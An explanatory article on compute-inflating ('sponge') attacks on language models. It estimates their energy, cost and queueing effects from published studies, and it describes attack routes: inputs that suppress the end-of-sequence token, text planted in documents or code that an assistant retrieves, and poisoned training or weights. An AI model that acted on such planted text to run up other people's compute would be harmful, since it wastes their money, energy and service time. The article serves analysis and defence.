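# How compute-inflating attacks on language models waste energy, slow shared services and drain batteries

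## What is a compute-inflating attack?

A compute-inflating attack uses an input, a tampered document or a tampered model to make a language model do far more work on a query than the query needs. Usually the model writes far more text than necessary, such as thousands of words where a few dozen would do. The answer may still be good, but the extra work wastes somebody's electricity, time or battery charge.

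Security researchers sort attacks by what they damage. Some expose secrets (confidentiality), some make a system give wrong results (integrity), and some make it slow or unreachable (availability). Compute-inflating attacks damage availability, as do denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody floods a server with requests until it cannot keep up. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two differ. A flood depends on the number of requests, so a provider can fight it by counting them. A single compute-inflating query can do damage through the work it makes the model do, even if it is well formed and of ordinary size. The most similar older attack targets text-matching software with a short string that makes the program run extremely slowly.

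Researchers use the terms sponge, energy-latency, slowdown, inference-cost and resource-consumption attacks to mean much the same thing. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, lists the problem as "Unbounded Consumption", as Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid note in *BenchOverflow* (2026). Plain prompts with no adversarial tuning, like those used in their study, can also cause overlong output. Whether a prompt counts as an attack therefore depends on the sender's intent, which a server cannot observe. A long answer loads the hardware in the same way whether the query was hostile or just hard.

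### Why output length drives cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. They answer a query in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. In both phases, the model stores intermediate results for every token in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

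The draft *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory speed. Each decode step reads all the model's weights and the growing KV cache to produce a single token. A server can use one reading of the weights for many users' requests, but each request still needs its own cache.

What stops the process is, in most cases, the model's own output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one of the candidates is a special end-of-sequence token. Once the model produces it, generation ends. Until then nothing in the model fixes how long the answer will be, so operators add an output cap, a limit on how many tokens one request may generate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, write the resulting cost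 as a sum over the steps:

C(T) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

Here T is the number of output tokens and c_t is the computation needed for step t. An attacker who can increase T increases the number of passes through the model. Each c_t is also slightly larger than the last, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. According to NVIDIA's *Metrics* page, the computation for that operation is proportional to the length of the text so far. Twenty times the output therefore means roughly twenty times the decode work, and more when the text gets very long. Longer outputs also cost more money. In March 2026 Zhang and colleagues listed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

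Before or between the visible parts of an answer, reasoning models generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide states that these tokens are hidden from developers who use its service but still take up room in the model's context window (the text it can handle at once) and appear on the bill. A post on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a 300-token answer that took 3,000 reasoning tokens, for which the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. Another thread on the forum, *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, says that the output cap covers reasoning and visible tokens together. A later version of the guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, says that developers can choose how much effort the model spends, with settings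 from "none" to "max" on some models, and that lower effort uses fewer tokens. An "ordinary" query therefore has no fixed output length even on one model, and a measured increase holds only for the settings used in the measurement.

### Four measures of a service

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of output. It includes any time in a queue as well as prefill. Time per output token is the average interval after that:

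time per output token = (total time − time to first token) ÷ (output tokens − 1)

Throughput is the number of requests or tokens the whole service completes per second. Utilisation, written ρ, is the fraction of the service's capacity in use.

Suppose a chatbot begins to reply after half a second and then produces a token every 50 milliseconds, which Gaikwad equates to 20 tokens a second or about 900 English words a minute. An answer of 201 tokens takes 0.5 + 200 × 0.05 = 10.5 seconds. If a hostile query makes the answer 20 times longer, or 4,020 tokens, it takes about 201 seconds, which is more than three minutes. The time to first token and the time per output token for that query stay the same, so an operator who watched only those two figures for it would notice nothing wrong.

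Suppose also that eight ordinary requests arrive every second, so the service generates about 1,600 tokens a second, and that its hardware can generate 2,000. Utilisation is then 0.8. Throughput measured in tokens per second can be misleading during an attack because it includes the inflated output. The service can generate a normal number of tokens per second while completing fewer requests, which is what users notice.

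### Routes to inflation

The simplest method is to use a text, image or sound input that makes the end-of-sequence token unlikely, so that the model keeps writing. Another is to use a query that looks harmless but triggers very long reasoning. In both cases the attacker has to get the input to the model. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reported answers up to 31.5 times longer than normal on a set of school mathematics problems. That was the maximum across the paper's experiments, and it was reached when the attacker had full access to the model's internals.

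An attacker can tamper with documents without ever contacting the service, by planting text in a web page, a code repository or the description of a software tool that somebody's assistant later retrieves. The person who asked the question has no part in the attack and may never learn why the answer took so long. Gu and colleagues cite one such attack that raised reasoning tokens up to 46-fold while the answers stayed correct.

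Some attacks tamper with the model itself, so that ordinary queries use extra compute. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls a small part of a network's training, for instance because the owner has outsourced it, can raise the energy the network uses on every later input. Other researchers have done the same by altering a trained model's weights. Inspecting incoming queries doesn't detect this tampering, because the queries are clean. An output cap enforced outside the model still limits the compute used for generation, because each output token takes one decode step, whatever triggered the generation, but it doesn't limit the compute used for prefill.

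Whichever route the attacker takes, the output can go wrong in two ways. In what Zhang and colleagues call overthinking, the model stays on task and eventually stops as usual, but only after a great deal of redundant reasoning or needless detail. In unbounded drift, the output no longer moves toward an ending. The model loops, repeats itself or keeps extending its own output, and agents may get stuck in loops of tool calls. Length alone does not distinguish the two, and overthinking can turn into drift, so Zhang and colleagues classify each case in their survey by what mainly keeps the output going.

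The difference matters when reading reported figures because a drifting model usually runs until it hits the cap on output length, so the increase is roughly the cap divided by the length of a normal answer. Gu and colleagues point out that this increase depends on the operator's settings as much as on the attack. They cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. A lower cap would have reduced the measured increase for any attack that ran to the limit, even if the attack itself stayed the same.

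### From sponge examples to agents

Work on the subject began in 2020 with ordinary neural networks, many of them image classifiers. Engineers had been saving energy by letting chips skip multiplications by zero, or by letting easy inputs leave a network early, and researchers found inputs that cancelled the savings. In June of that year, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its best-known name in *Sponge Examples*. Shumailov defined sponge examples in a talk that October as inputs designed to maximise energy consumption and latency. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, credit the 2020 paper with bringing availability into a field that had concentrated on integrity and confidentiality. At worst, an input to an image classifier can make the whole network run once without any savings. Models that generate sequences have no such limit, and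 the effects in *Sponge Examples* were already larger on language than on images. Attacks on translation and image captioning followed in 2021 and 2022, on speech recognition in 2023 and on large chat models in 2024. Reasoning models became a target in 2025 because they are designed to reason at length before answering. By early 2026 researchers were attacking agents, programs in which a model calls tools and acts on the results over many steps, and one attack drove a single task past 60,000 tokens.

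### What a few expensive queries add up to

Two numbers decide how much a compute-inflating attack adds to a service's total work. The cost multiplier M is the cost of an attacked query divided by the cost of an ordinary one on the same system. The attacker share f is the fraction of all requests that are hostile. Take N requests and let an ordinary one cost 1 unit. The ordinary requests cost N(1 − f) in total and the hostile ones cost NfM. Add them and divide by N, the cost if every request had been ordinary:

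(1 − f) + fM = 1 + f(M − 1)

With f = 1% and M = 20, total work rises by 19% (1 + 0.01 × 19 = 1.19). One request in a hundred then accounts for about 17% of the work (0.20 out of 1.19). In the chatbot example, utilisation would rise from 0.80 to about 0.95. To add the same load with ordinary queries, an attacker would have to send 19 extra requests for every hundred the service already handles, which is much easier to spot.

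The formula keeps the total number of requests fixed, so hostile requests replace ordinary ones. If they are added to the usual traffic instead, the increase in this example is slightly larger, about 20%. Fewer hostile requests can add the same 19% if each uses more compute, for example one request in a thousand at 191 times the normal amount.

M is hard to estimate from most papers because it measures compute, while they report output length. Gu and colleagues use an equation of the same shape, 1 + f(A − 1), but their f is the share of a system's running time that one stage normally takes, and A is the factor by which the attack slows that stage. They apply it to driving software, where an attack slowed object tracking about 454-fold but the full camera pipeline only about 28-fold, because tracking normally takes a few per cent of the time. The same correction applies to a chatbot. If decode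 accounts for 90% of an ordinary query's compute, output twenty times as long gives M = 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1, before counting the extra compute that later tokens need.

The denominator can also make a ratio misleading. One attack on reasoning models has a headline ratio of 286.7, but that figure compares the output's length with the length of the attacker's own prompt. Gu and colleagues note that the attack produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries did, and this figure is closer to M.

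### Who is harmed

The provider of a service loses processor time and electricity, and bears the cost itself when users pay nothing or a flat fee. When customers pay by the token, much of the cost passes to whoever sent the query, including a customer whose assistant has retrieved a tampered document. Zhang and colleagues also consider a dishonest provider that deliberately makes its model wordy to increase bills.

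A compute-inflating attack can slow the service for other users who sent ordinary queries. Their requests share processors and KV cache memory with the attacker's, so they may wait longer for the first token or receive text more slowly. The effect on them should be measured by their own delay, since the duration of the attacker's query is a poor guide to it.

A phone, robot or car that runs its own model typically doesn't share its computer with strangers or rely on a data centre, so an attack harms the owner by draining the battery or delaying results until they are no longer useful. An early research summary, which Schneier shared in *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks*, named drained phone batteries and slowed vision in self-driving cars. Miao and colleagues, writing about language models in 2026, list robots and autonomous vehicles that respond too late. For such devices, the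 size of the increase in computation can be a poor guide to the harm. Gu and colleagues write that a fivefold slowdown does no operational damage if the device still meets its deadline, but a slowdown of 1.5 times can be catastrophic if it makes the device miss it.

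## How much extra energy does an inflated query use?

A query's energy use is the power the hardware draws multiplied by the time it works on the query. One watt for one second is a joule, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour (Wh). Attack researchers mostly report joules for a single graphics processor (GPU), while companies report watt-hours for a whole data centre, so the figures need converting before they can be compared.

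A chip draws static power whenever it is on, and dynamic power that rises with activity. Shumailov and colleagues designed sponge examples to raise both activity and running time. With language models, running time matters far more. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) note in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* that one pass through an ordinary neural network takes nearly the same number of arithmetic operations whatever the input contains. Attackers therefore aim for longer output, which takes more passes.

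### Where the electricity goes

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 and estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. The accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that run the model) used 0.14 Wh of that, and the CPUs and memory alongside them used 0.06 Wh. Machines that Google keeps idle for traffic spikes and failures used 0.02 Wh, and cooling, power conversion and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh.

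A commercial server usually runs continuous batching, which means it generates tokens for many requests together and admits a new request as soon as another finishes. Energy per token is power divided by throughput, and batching raises throughput much more than it raises power. Suppose a GPU draws 300 watts while it generates 50 tokens a second for one user, so each token takes 6 joules. If the same GPU draws 600 watts while it serves 16 users together at 600 tokens a second, each token takes 1 joule. Most of the saving comes from using each reading of the model's weights for the whole batch. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, write that energy per token generally keeps falling as the batch grows, until the KV cache runs out of room.

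### When energy grows faster than length

For outputs of moderate length, energy rises roughly in a straight line. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples*, found this on models that describe images and videos, with outputs of up to 512 tokens. The line has the form

E = a + bT

where T is the number of output tokens, b is the energy per token and a is a fixed amount for processing the input.

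For very long texts, energy use grows faster than length, because relating each new token to the earlier ones (attention) takes more and more work. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) derives an energy formula in which the number of operations grows with T·N + T²·d, where T is the length of the whole text, N is the number of weights in the model and d is the width of its internal vectors. Doubling the text doubles the first term and quadruples the second. N is in the billions and d is usually in the thousands, so the second term matters little until the text is long.

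On a busy server, memory limits also raise the energy used per token as outputs grow longer. Yang and Armour ran four reasoning models with output caps of up to 128,000 tokens and compared the first 8,000 or so tokens of output with the last. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9. The KV cache stayed nearly full throughout, and as each request took up more of it, the number of requests running together fell to between 19% and 37% of its initial level. GPU power fell only to between 78% and 94%. A GPU that draws nine-tenths of its former power for a fifth of its former throughput uses 4.5 times as much energy per token. The increase is small for answers that end within a few thousand tokens and considerable for those that run to tens of thousands.

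### What an ordinary query uses

Google's figure is still the best-documented one for a commercial chatbot. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by energy per prompt and took the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They did not average over all prompts because a small share of them, some with very high token counts, used a disproportionate amount of energy.

Other estimates for ordinary chat are close to it. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025, without explaining the method, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated 0.3 Wh in the same year. Microsoft researchers put a typical query at 0.31 Wh in 2026, according to a summary by IntuitionLabs. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, gathered 134 published estimates and converted them to a common basis that includes the server and its cooling but leaves out idle machines. Some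 of the resulting values are:

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Answer to a very long input (about 100,000 tokens) | 40 | none given | 1 |
| One task handed to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The figure in the first row is fairly reliable. The reasoning figure is much less reliable because nine of its ten estimates come from one study that modelled the energy instead of metering it, though the Microsoft study's value for long reasoning answers, about 3.9 Wh, is close to that figure.

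Measurements on open models show how much a legitimate setting can change energy use. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of runs with reasoning on and off, using the same weights and hardware within each pair, and found that reasoning multiplied GPU energy by 3.7 on average. The increase is far larger for some models. In results that Fortune (2025) reported, one of Microsoft's Phi 4 reasoning models used about 18 Wh over a set of test prompts with reasoning off and 9,462 Wh with it on, more than 500 times as much. OpenAI's largest open model used 5,313 Wh at its "low" setting and 8,504 Wh at "high".

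These baselines also go out of date quickly. Google cut the energy of its median prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly through better models.

### What the attacks added

Shumailov and colleagues compared sponge examples with ordinary inputs of the same number of characters, running one input at a time on a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. With sponge examples, the GPU used 1.1 to 26.6 times the normal energy on language-understanding tasks and 4.3 to 30.8 times on translation. The largest increase was for an English-to-German translation, from 28 joules to 875 joules (0.24 Wh). Google's median prompt five years later also used 0.24 Wh, but the older figure covers only the graphics card.

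Those results are for an attacker with full access to the model. When the researchers reused inputs made for one translation model on three others, GPU energy rose by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8. On image classifiers the increase was 1–3%, estimated on a simulated chip because the effect was too small to measure reliably on a GPU.

Later papers quote this work inconsistently, partly because its own figures vary. The abstract of June 2020 gave an energy increase "by a factor of 10 to 200", and the revised abstract of May 2021 gives 30. Two tables in the revised paper list 27.8 and 40.9 for what appears to be the same English-to-German model. The most striking number, 6,000, is the factor by which the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator increased. Shumailov and colleagues could not measure energy there, so their suggestion that it also rose by a factor in the thousands is a guess.

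Gao and colleagues made small changes to images and videos so that models would describe them at length. They tested four image models and three video models from 2022–2024 on a single GPU. The average energy used per image or video rose by factors of about 2 to 43. The largest increase, from 9.5 joules to 407, was for BLIP, a small captioning model that normally writes ten tokens. InstructBLIP, which normally writes about 64 tokens, went from 152 joules to 316.

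Energy use and output length can grow by quite different factors. One video model, VideoChat-2, wrote 12 times as much under attack but used only 8.6 times the energy. A straight line through its averages with and without the attack gives about 7.7 joules per token plus a fixed 45 joules, presumably for processing the video, which happens once regardless of the description's length.

In *DRAINCODE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that plants text in the existing code a coding assistant looks up before it writes new code. They measured four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, using two sets of programming tasks and an output cap of 1,024 tokens. Most of the resulting programs still worked. In the worst of the eight combinations of model and task set, the share of tasks solved fell by about an eighth.

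Their abstract gives an energy increase of up to 49%, but this is the smallest of the eight results in their main table. The largest is 1,500%, or 16 times the normal energy, and it comes from the same model on the other set of tasks. The reason is easy to see from the joules:

| CodeQwen 7B | Normal output (tokens) | Attacked output (tokens) | Normal energy (J) | Attacked energy (J) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
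| Completing functions in a repository | 457 | 995 | 5,511 | 8,227 | 1.5 |
| Short open-ended problems | 37 | 866 | 472 | 7,547 | 16 |

The attacked queries use about the same energy in both cases. All eight attacked averages fall between 7,500 and 8,900 joules, or 2.1 to 2.5 Wh, because most of the outputs ran close to the cap. The ratio therefore depends mainly on the normal output length. The difference in energy between attacked and normal queries, about 2,700 joules in the first row and 7,100 in the second, is the starting point for estimating how much electricity this attack wastes.

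### What the GPU's meter leaves out

All three groups measure GPU energy through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which reports readings from the graphics card's own sensors. These readings exclude the CPUs, main memory, power-supply losses, cooling and any idle machines. Wang and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that the GPU does nearly all the computing. It may do so, but at Google the CPUs and memory still used 0.06 Wh for every 0.14 Wh used by the accelerators.

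Elsworth and colleagues' split implies that the full energy figure is 1.72 times the active accelerator energy. Bahi applied this factor to 0.10 Wh, a narrower figure Google also published, which covers only accelerators in the company's most efficient data centres. This gave 0.17 Wh, more than a quarter below the true 0.24 Wh. A fixed factor accounts for the missing equipment but not for how busy the machines were.

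Leaving out the energy used outside the GPU causes less error in a ratio than in a number of joules, because much of that energy grows along with the GPU's. With Google's split, if an attack multiplies the energy of the accelerators, processors and memory by 20, cooling energy grows in proportion, and the idle reserve stays the same, the total rises by a factor of about 18.

Shumailov and colleagues warned that NVML's sensor readings can be unstable when power fluctuates or software samples them very often, and that short runs are hard to measure. In some remote tests they found differences of up to tenfold between two servers with similar configurations. *DRAINCODE* also contains puzzling energy readings. Wang and colleagues reused text made for one model against another, and in four of twelve such tests on the repository tasks, the measured energy fell below normal even though the output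 was longer and took more time. In one case the output grew by a third while the energy dropped by a third, which is possible only if the GPU's average power halved. The researchers summarized the effect as an increase of at least 70%, which doesn't fit that result. Small differences in this table probably mean little.

### From a laboratory GPU to a busy server

In a laboratory test, a query usually has the GPU to itself, so all of the GPU's power counts towards that query. This makes the energy per token very high. Shumailov and colleagues state that they processed one input at a time, and the speed of the models in *DRAINCODE*, about 24 tokens a second, suggests the same was true there. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a benchmark on consumer hardware, a model with only 4 billion weights used 3,590 joules, or 1 Wh, to reason through one prompt in about 1,970 tokens.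 That is four times Google's median for a prompt, which includes the prompt's share of the whole data centre's energy use.

On a shared server, the same extra tokens may use much less additional energy. If the batch has room, the GPU would read the weights anyway, and its power rises only slightly when one more request joins. If the server is already full, its power can't rise much further. The electricity bill then barely changes, but energy is wasted because the server produces fewer ordinary answers with the same amount.

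Very long outputs can cause the opposite error. They fill the KV cache, which shrinks the batch and raises the energy per token for every request on the server, as in Yang and Armour's runs. Tests with a single request and a cap of 512 or 1,024 tokens can't detect this effect. A laboratory ratio is therefore likely to overstate the extra energy on a half-empty server, but may understate it on a full one if the attacked outputs reach tens of thousands of tokens.

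### From tokens to a fleet's daily energy

A rough calculation for a large chatbot needs five assumptions:

- The service answers one billion messages a day, the volume OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in December 2024.
- An ordinary answer has 340 tokens and uses 0.34 Wh on average. The energy is Bahi's value for a short answer, and the length is a convenient choice within the 250 to 500 tokens that the definition allows.
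- All of this energy grows in line with output, at 1 Wh per 1,000 tokens. This slightly overstates the increase, because reading the prompt is a fixed cost.
- A hostile query makes the answer 20 times longer, or 6,800 tokens. That is short enough to ignore the surcharge on late tokens.
- One message in a hundred is hostile, and the total number of messages stays the same.

A hostile answer then uses 6.8 Wh, which is 6.46 Wh more than an ordinary one. Ten million of them a day add 64.6 megawatt-hours to a normal total of 340, the 19% increase given by the load formula. Averaged over the day, the extra draw is about 2.7 megawatts, enough to supply roughly 2,200 American homes by Epoch AI's figure for household consumption. Over a year, the extra energy comes to about 0.004% of the 565 terawatt-hours that the research firm Gartner, cited by Bahi, projected for the world's data centres in 2026.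 The energy matters to the company that pays for it, but even ten million hostile chat queries a day would add very little to the load on a national grid.

The energy per token is the least certain of the five assumptions. One analyst's estimate for coding agents, in Bahi's database, is 1.95 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, which would nearly double the extra energy to 126 megawatt-hours a day. A typical measurement from *DRAINCODE*, 8.3 joules per token, would give about 257 megawatt-hours a day after multiplying by 1.72 to cover the rest of the data centre. That is four times the original estimate, even though the model has only 7 billion weights. The figure is so high mainly because the laboratory GPU served one request at a time.

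The type of service matters even more. If the billion messages were reasoning queries at 4.7 Wh each, the same 1% of hostile traffic would add about 890 megawatt-hours a day, or 37 megawatts. With an agent, just doubling the work in one 150 Wh coding task wastes as much energy as 23 of the hostile chat answers above. However, Bahi's figure for agents is based on the usage logs of individual analysts and is among the least certain in the database.

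## How can a few expensive requests slow a shared service?

How long a compute-inflating attack makes other users wait depends on how the server orders and combines requests. The simplest server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Most commercial chatbots instead use continuous batching, which changes the delay considerably. But the simple server shows why a moderate increase in total work can cause a very large increase in delay.

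### One request at a time

Suppose that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and that nobody gives up and leaves. The average time a request spends in the queue is then

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result of queueing theory. λ is the average number of requests that arrive per unit of time, and S is the time the server takes to process one request. E[S²] is the average of the squared processing times. ρ is utilisation, which on this server equals λ multiplied by the average processing time.

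Suppose every ordinary request takes 1 unit of time and 0.4 requests arrive per unit, so utilisation is 0.4. An attacker then makes 5% of the requests take 20 times as long.

| | Before the attack | During the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 1 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 | 1.95-fold |
| Utilisation (ρ) | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.95 = 0.78 | 1.95-fold |
| Average squared processing time | 1 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 400 = 20.95 | 21-fold |
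| Average wait (W) | 0.33 | 19.05 | 57-fold |

The total work has not quite doubled, and the server is still idle 22% of the time, yet the average wait is 57 times as long. If one unit is ten seconds, the wait grows from about 3 seconds to more than 3 minutes. Including the ten seconds of processing, an ordinary user now gets a complete answer after 200 seconds instead of 13, which is 15 times as long.

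The square arises because a long request is more likely to be running when another user arrives and also has more time left to run, and these two effects multiply. In the example, the server spends 40% of its time on hostile requests (0.4 × 0.05 × 20), and a user who arrives during one waits 10 units on average for it to finish. Averaged over all arrivals, that wait is 4 units. Ordinary requests already running add only 0.19 units. Dividing by 1 − ρ accounts for the other people in the queue. It multiplies the 4.19 units by about 4.5, whereas before the attack it multiplied 0.2 units by 1.7.

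Adding the same load through ordinary requests would slow the service far less. The attacker would have to send 95 extra requests for every hundred the server already handles, and the average wait would rise to only 1.8 units. Packing the extra work into fewer requests makes the wait longer. If 0.5% of requests take 191 times as long, the total work is the same as in the table, but the average wait is 167 units. Utilisation is 0.78 in all three cases, so an operator who monitored only utilisation could not tell them apart.

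Below full utilisation, every request is eventually answered, and the only harm is delay. If hostile requests take 20 times as long as ordinary ones and utilisation starts at 0.4, the server reaches its limit when 7.9% of requests are hostile. Beyond that point, work arrives faster than the server can finish it, so the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts and the server completes fewer ordinary requests per minute. A test that keeps its server constantly busy therefore measures lost throughput, and is a poor guide to how long users would wait on a server with spare capacity.

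### Longer queues on rented servers

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, attacked a service that they had set up themselves on rented cloud hardware. They used Hugging Face's inference endpoints, on which customers can run open models, and deployed StableLM, a 7-billion-weight model from 2023, with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens. They tried three set-ups:

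- one NVIDIA A10 GPU with 10 users, of whom one was an attacker
- four A10s with 30 users, of whom three were attackers
- two A100s with 100 users, of whom five were attackers

They compared each case with a run without attackers. They measured the average time from an ordinary user's request to the full answer and the number of requests the server completed per minute.

Ordinary users waited much longer in the queue, but once the server started on their requests, processing took about as long as before. This matches the queue formula. The researchers write that throughput was "almost cut off". They present both results only in a chart, without exact figures. They followed Hugging Face's standard deployment instructions but don't name a version of the serving software.

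Throughput fell by more than the extra tokens alone would explain. In Dong and colleagues' other tests, StableLM's ordinary outputs averaged 388 tokens, so an output that runs to the 4,096-token limit is about ten times as long. If one request in ten is hostile and the server is always busy, the load formula 1 + f(M − 1) gives nearly twice the work per request, which would cut throughput by about half. If five requests in a hundred are hostile, throughput would fall by about a third. The larger drop may have occurred because the ordinary requests in the service test were much shorter, or because the attackers sent more requests per person than the other users did. Dong and colleagues also mention that an overloaded server may repeatedly load and unload requests, which wastes time that neither formula includes.

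They offer their own formula for the average latency per request. It adds up the output tokens of all requests, divides by the number of requests the server can process at once, and multiplies by the time per step. Dividing the result by the number of requests gives the load formula again, apart from a constant factor. This is a good estimate of how much server time an average request uses, but it leaves out which requests wait behind others, so it cannot show waiting times growing faster than the load.

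The attack's strength depended heavily on the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At a temperature of 0.1, 98% of the attacked StableLM outputs reached a cap of 1,024 tokens, but only 33% did at 0.7, a more typical setting for a chatbot.

The same prompts also seem to have lost their effect on newer models. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on eight reasoning models, most of them from 2025. The hostile prompts produced an average of 271 to 720 reasoning tokens, depending on prompt length, while short factual questions produced 1,222. Engorgio prompts work best on the model they were made for, which may partly explain the failure. Still, the service test is evidence about queues on a small rented server in 2024, and a provider running a current model shouldn't expect these particular prompts to cause the same slowdown.

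### How many ordinary requests get through

Liu and colleagues' own attack is the one with the headline ratio of 286.7. To estimate its effect on other users, they simulated a server that closely resembles the one in the queue formula. It had eight A100 GPUs, and each request occupied all eight until it finished, while later requests waited in order of arrival. (A caption in the appendix describes the hardware as a pool of eight workers instead. If the workers handled separate requests, each request took about eight times as long as the estimates below, but the ratios stay the same.)

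The ordinary requests were 100 short factual questions from a test set called SimpleQA. The researchers replaced between 0% and 10% of them with hostile prompts, and repeated the simulation with four output caps. They didn't name the model that the server ran. These are the results with 10% hostile requests:

| Output cap (tokens) | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack | Ordinary requests per minute, 10% hostile | Fall | Hostile share of computing time | Seconds per ordinary request, no attack | Seconds per ordinary request, 10% hostile |
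|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 8,192 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 16,384 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 32,768 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% | 7.0 | 5.0 |

If the server was never idle, the values in the last two columns can be calculated from the others by dividing the computing time left for ordinary requests in each minute by the number of ordinary requests completed.

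In the bottom row, hostile requests take 64.3% of the time, leaving 35.7% for ordinary requests. Ordinary throughput fell by less than 64.3% because the ordinary requests in the attacked run were shorter, averaging 5.0 seconds instead of 7.0. If their average length had stayed the same, throughput would have fallen to about 3.0 requests a minute instead of 4.28.

Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but there is a possible reason in their appendix, which lists the results for every percentage point of hostile traffic. Under the highest cap, the average ordinary request took 7.0 seconds with no attack, 6.4 with 1% hostile requests, 5.5 with 2% and 5.1 with 3%. After that it hardly changed. The first few questions that the researchers replaced with hostile ones may have happened to have very long answers. With only 100 questions, three answers of about 70 seconds each would raise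 the average by two seconds. This explanation also fits the top row. No answer can run that long under the lowest cap, and the average there stays almost constant.

If this is right, the simulation removed some of the most expensive ordinary requests when it added the hostile ones, so the 49.8% fall understates the harm. With the same mix of ordinary questions, the fall would have been about 64%. The figures are also somewhat noisy. Without any attack, the server completed more requests under the highest cap than under the 16,384-token cap, although a higher cap can't make answers shorter. A difference of 8% between two runs therefore means little.

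In the same table, a hostile request under the highest cap took about 81 seconds, or 16 times as long as an ordinary one. Under the lowest cap, it took 3.4 times as long. Under the highest cap, hostile requests used 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of traffic, and 48.3% when they made up 5%.

The multiplier of 16 depends on which prompts the hostile ones are compared with. The eight reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens on the hostile prompts, about 16 times as many as on the SimpleQA questions. On problems from a school mathematics competition, they produced 12,338. If a service's users mostly asked questions of that difficulty, the hostile prompts would produce only 1.6 times as much reasoning as normal, and replacing a tenth of the traffic with them would add about 6% to the total work.

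Liu and colleagues didn't report waiting times, but the queue formula gives rough estimates. Suppose every ordinary request takes 5 seconds and every hostile one 81, and ordinary traffic alone would keep the server busy 30% of the time. If a tenth of the requests become hostile, the average wait rises from about 1 second to about 83 seconds. At a starting utilisation of 40%, the same attack would push the load slightly above capacity, and the queue would keep growing. A real server with eight A100s would normally process many requests together, so these waits describe the simulated server and not a typical commercial one.

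### When memory runs out

A server that processes requests side by side can also run out of memory, because KV caches accumulate when hostile requests arrive faster than they finish. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ThinkTrap* on a small server with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, consumer cards from 2018. The server ran an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model through Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models. The researchers set the output cap at 32,768 tokens and sent 100 hostile prompts at ten a minute, because commercial services commonly allow a user that many.

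Li and colleagues estimate that each prompt caused around four minutes of computation. At ten prompts a minute, about 40 were running before the earliest ones finished. Memory use started at no more than 4 gigabytes per GPU and reached 8 gigabytes on the busiest one after 80 prompts. This was close to the limit because the software reserves part of each GPU's memory, and many requests then failed or timed out. The server partly recovered but remained slow, and its memory filled up again until the next crash.

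Another result from the same experiment shows that this server was very weak. When the researchers limited every output to 256 tokens, the server still slowed down considerably, and it stayed stable only with a limit of 128. Ten 256-token outputs a minute amount to about 43 tokens a second, which the server apparently couldn't sustain. The small chatbot in the earlier examples can generate 2,000 tokens a second. Chatbot answers are ordinarily about 256 tokens long, so ten ordinary users a minute would probably have overloaded this server without any attack. The experiment shows how memory runs out, but not how many prompts a commercial service could withstand.

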